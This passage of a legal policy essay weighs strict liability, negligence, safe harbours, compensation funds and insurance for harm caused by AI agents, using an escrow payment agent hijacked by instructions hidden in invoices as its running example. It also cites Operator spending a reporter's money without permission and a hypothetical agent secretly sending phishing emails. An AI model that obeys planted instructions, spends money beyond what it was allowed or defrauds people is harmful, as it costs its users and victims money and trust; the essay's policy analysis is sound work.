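Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability mainly because it makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they receive only part of the benefit. If a developer had to pay whenever somebody misused information about safe doses of a medicine, it would make its model refuse questions about doses far too often. Under negligence, the developer would be liable only if its decision to let the model answer was unjustified. He also points out that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for its developer to foresee, or easily insure against, every kind of misuse.

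Shavell would deal with the first problem by subsidising beneficial activities while keeping strict liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also favours grants, tax credits and prizes. Ramakrishnan answers that a developer with a generous subsidy would still suppress any abilities that exposed it to lawsuits. To prevent that, the government would have to subsidise particular abilities in particular circumstances, which would be extremely hard to administer.

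His argument is convincing for the model developer, whose model may help a million people for every one it harms. It is weaker for the developer of a payment agent, because that developer knows what its product is for and the escrow firm pays for most of the benefit. Holding a payment to an unfamiliar account also deprives people of less than withholding medical advice does.

Geistfeld raises a different objection in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Many injured people already have insurance, such as health cover. If businesses must insure against the same injuries, customers pay twice through higher prices, and the extra cost may exceed the benefit of greater safety. That seems less of a concern for stolen escrow money, because few clients separately insure deposits held by an escrow firm.

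### The case for strict liability

Weil argues that courts ask too narrow a question when they decide whether somebody took reasonable care. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver should have bought a lighter car. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Strict liability, he says, would encourage "optimal rather than merely reasonable precautions", including changes to a system's architecture that the company is best placed to identify.

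The history of separation supports his view. Negligence law gave developers little reason to invent this design before researchers published it in 2025, but having to pay for every theft would have given them a reason to look for it.

Ramakrishnan replies that negligence law can already reach the decision to release a dangerous system. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Jury instructions also don't distinguish between care and activity. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions.

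This answers the claim that negligence law can't affect such decisions but doesn't fully answer the argument about invention. Under negligence, a developer that discovers a better design may raise the standard that courts later apply to it. If nobody discovers one, the client struggles to show what the developer should have done differently.

Courts already impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and that the newer Restatement excludes activities in common use. Paying invoices is very common, so the escrow client would probably need a new statute.

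Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which would let a victim recover from the model developer by proving that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. His example is an agent that secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities after a user tells it to start a profitable internet business.

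The foreseeability condition makes the bill much less useful against prompt injection. The escrow developer adapted the model and knew, or should have known, that outsiders could plant instructions. The model developer would therefore probably escape strict liability under the bill, and the client would still have to prove that the agent's developer was negligent.

In *AI Entities as AI Agents* (2020), the legal scholar Anat Lior also supports strict liability, but on different grounds. She proposes treating an AI system like an employee and making the person or company it works for answer for its wrongs. This would give the client a simple claim and spare courts from examining the system's design. But if the escrow firm counts as the employer, the firm would bear nearly all the liability. It would cap payments, and the developer would redesign the agent only if the firm could force it to.

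### Safe harbours, compensation funds and a minimum standard

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) compares ordinary tort liability with two alternatives. A safe harbour gives companies immunity in exchange for measures such as independent audits and public disclosure. A no-fault fund pays victims regardless of who was to blame. Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is interested in how to combine the three approaches.

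Haykel's examples show why someone might want an alternative to proving fault. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without permission, although OpenAI had built safeguards meant to stop such purchases. He concludes that agents can cause harm even when nobody has been grossly negligent. A lawsuit over $31 would make no sense, but a fund could repay the reporter.

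Whether a safe harbour leads to safer design depends on the standard it enforces. If auditors insisted on separation, the escrow developer would build it to gain immunity, and would know in advance that it had done enough. If they accepted a written security policy and a filter, the developer could gain immunity with little effort and leave the agent almost as easy to hijack. That would be worse than ordinary negligence law, because the client couldn't argue to a jury that the developer should have done more. Existing state safe harbours for data breaches already carry some of this risk.

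A fund would pay the client quickly, but it could weaken the incentive to prevent thefts. Suppose 1,000 developers, each with one customer, share the fund's costs equally, and every customer has a payment cap. A developer that spends $2,000 on separation saves the fund $4,500 a year, but its own contribution falls by only $4.50. The fund could restore the incentive by charging each developer according to the thefts from its own agents. It would then need to investigate which agent had caused each loss, which would slow its payments.

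In *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), the cybersecurity lawyer Jim Dempsey proposes separate standards for the product and for the process of making it. The legal minimum would be a list of well-known flaws that no software should contain. Courts would judge less obvious flaws much as they judge defective product designs. Developers that followed secure development practices would have a safe harbour for hard-to-detect flaws, but not for those on the list.

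This suits payment agents fairly well. Legislators or a standards body could list any agent that can send money to a new account because of something it read, with no check outside the model. A judge could apply that test without understanding how a language model works. Someone would have to keep the list up to date, or developers would treat an old minimum as all the law expects. The safe harbour needs more caution, because a company can follow an exemplary process and still decide to let an agent read invoices and pay them unsupervised.

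### Would developers stop looking for flaws?

A developer that tests its agent may create evidence against itself. If an internal report shows that hidden text can trigger a payment, the client can use it to prove that the developer knew of the danger, and perhaps to claim punitive damages. The developer can avoid creating such evidence by not testing. Ramakrishnan defends negligence but considers this incentive one of the most serious weaknesses of tort law, because society depends heavily on AI companies to discover the risks of their own products.

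Strict liability would help the client a little, since the client wouldn't need to show what the developer knew. But punitive damages would still depend on that knowledge, and every victim would still have to prove which system caused the loss. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between publishing a model for anyone to download and running it on its own servers, where it can log how people use it. Publishing the model makes harm harder to trace. Under negligence, a jury could hold that riskier choice against the developer, but under strict liability nothing offsets the advantage the developer gains when harm is hard to trace.

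He suggests that legislators increase damages when a developer failed to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose harm, or failed to hire independent investigators. For catastrophes, he would also consider penalties for omitting a specific precaution that a comparable developer had used. With payment agents, such penalties would put pressure on the whole industry to adopt separation as soon as one company did. He doubts that any of these penalties would be enough, and wants regulators to require testing before harm occurs.

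The risk that test results will be used in court can discourage developers from testing their agents, but the size of this effect is uncertain. OpenAI and Anthropic publish how often planted instructions fool their models, even though a claimant could quote those figures in court. Their customers want to see the figures, and an outside researcher might find the weakness anyway, as happened with EchoLeak. American evidence law also generally prevents claimants from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the earlier design was careless or defective. This lets a developer fix its agent after a theft without the fix being treated as an admission of fault, but it doesn't protect the tests the developer ran beforehand.

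### Paperwork in place of protection

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, expect companies to respond to liability by buying insurance, but doubt that insurers will make those companies safer. They base this on more than two decades of cyber insurance. Most cyber insurers assess a company's security with a long questionnaire. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) gives the example of a company that truthfully reports using multi-factor authentication but has forgotten to switch it on for some old accounts.

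Insurers can't measure security well, so they mostly set premiums by revenue and industry. A company that improves its security therefore pays about the same as one that doesn't. The lawyers insurers send to manage an incident sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were missing, in case a claimant obtains the report. Schwarcz and Wolff fear that AI insurers will likewise demand "symbolic safeguards" that reduce legal exposure without reducing risk.

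An insurer might ask whether a person approves an agent's large payments, and the firm might answer yes even though its employee clicks through 60 approvals a day without reading them. A response published by the Institute for Law & AI treats it as an open question whether insurers will spread good practice or merely tick boxes, though its author works for an AI insurance company and so has an interest in the answer. Insurers can also test an agent directly by sending it malicious invoices, which is easier than inspecting every computer in a large company.

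Negligence gives developers a reason to produce policies, training records and warnings, because these may impress a jury. Those documents are much less valuable under strict liability, since the developer pays for the theft whether or not it had warned the firm. But strict liability loses most of this advantage if the developer's insurer charges the same premium regardless of design.

### Can courts judge an agent's architecture?

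The torts scholars Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin warned that trials over self-driving vehicles would turn into costly disputes over "esoteric, alleged engineering failures". Ramakrishnan thinks such fears are exaggerated. In car cases, courts examine a manufacturer's policies, decisions and accident rates. They don't need to explain a model's inner workings, just as they don't need neuroscience to decide whether a driver was careless.

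Architectural safeguards are generally easier for a court to understand than the model they surround. A judge can find out whether an invoice could trigger a payment to an unapproved account. It is harder to decide whether separating invoice content from payment controls was worth spending $2,000, because that depends on how often attacks happen, and the developer has most of the evidence about that. If a court mistakenly decides that a filter is enough, developers have little legal reason to do more.

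Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff offered a way around this in 1972. They proposed that courts ask which party was in the best position to weigh the costs of accidents and precautions and act on the result, instead of weighing those costs themselves. For the agent's design, that party is plainly the developer. The fifth rule would leave that calculation to the developer, and the court would have the much simpler task of judging only the firm's conduct, such as whether it had switched off a payment hold.

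Making the firm pay for its share of fault also answers the objection that strict liability makes deployers careless. In the escrow example, making the developer alone liable wastes only $200 a year, because separation prevents most of the expected losses. But a firm that never had to pay might give its agent access to $5 million instead of $500,000. Even with separation, expected losses from theft would then rise from $1,000 a year to $10,000. A developer could try to prevent this through its contract, but it can't monitor how every customer sets permissions.

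### What happened to security after breach laws

Nobody has measured how liability affects the design of AI agents. The closest American evidence comes from laws that require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen. California passed the first in 2002, and every state had one by 2018. These laws helped victims identify whom to sue. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, in which breached companies spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people.

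Murciano-Goroff (2019), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?*, examined archived records of the software that ran the websites of 213,810 companies. Companies with older software were more likely to suffer a breach. After California's disclosure law, companies based there used software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, judging by the change at companies elsewhere. The difference averaged only about ten days, or about a month at the thousand most popular websites. Murciano-Goroff calls the effect modest, though the comparison may understate it because the law also covered companies in other states with Californian customers.

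Researchers disagree about whether breach notification laws reduced breaches. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023), by Vaaler and Greenwood, compared states before and after they passed these laws and found no fall in the number or size of breaches. The estimates were precise enough to make a large effect unlikely, and the result held for different types of company, breach and law. Other researchers using a similar method found a significant fall, and that companies subject to the laws were more likely to appoint executives with computing expertise. Counting breaches is difficult in all such studies, because a law that makes companies disclose more of them can hide a real improvement in security.

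Stricter consequences may reduce breaches more than disclosure alone. In *Fool Me Twice?*, Buckman, Hashim and colleagues (2019) followed organisations that had already suffered one breach between 2005 and 2016. They compared state rules that made a breach more costly, such as a right for victims to sue, with rules that excused companies from notifying anyone. Rules that raised the cost of a breach reduced later breaches by up to 50%, depending on the rule. The sample excludes companies that never had a breach, so it doesn't establish that the same rules prevent first breaches.

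Studies of identity theft offer less support for private lawsuits. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that disclosure laws reduced identity theft by an average of 6.1%. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2023) compared each state with a weighted combination of other states and found that letting victims sue had little effect. It also found that requiring companies to notify a state regulator reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%, while requiring notices even for low-risk breaches increased them by 4%. These figures measure security only indirectly, because identity theft can also fall when people who receive a warning freeze their credit.

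Safe harbours have a mixed record too. Some states excused companies from notifying anyone of a breach if the stolen data was encrypted. Murciano-Goroff describes research by Miller and Tucker (2011) showing that hospitals in such states encrypted more. But Miller and Tucker found no fall in data losses among hospitals that used encryption, partly because it doesn't stop dishonest staff who already have access. A safe harbour for AI agents could likewise get developers to adopt the safeguard it names without reducing thefts, if attackers have another way in.

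Reputation doesn't seem to be a reliable substitute for liability. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), Hydari, Liang and Telang found that a large American retailer's revenue did not fall after it disclosed a major breach. If customers keep buying from a company that lost their data, they are unlikely to punish a software supplier whose name they never learn.

The breach laws were a fairly weak test of liability because victims still had to sue, find a court that recognised the harm, and trace it to one company's breach. Britain's receiving banks routinely had to pay their share of each reimbursement, and those with the worst records improved most. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers will redesign their agents if they expect to pay after most thefts, and much less readily if they expect only lawsuits that they will probably win or settle cheaply.
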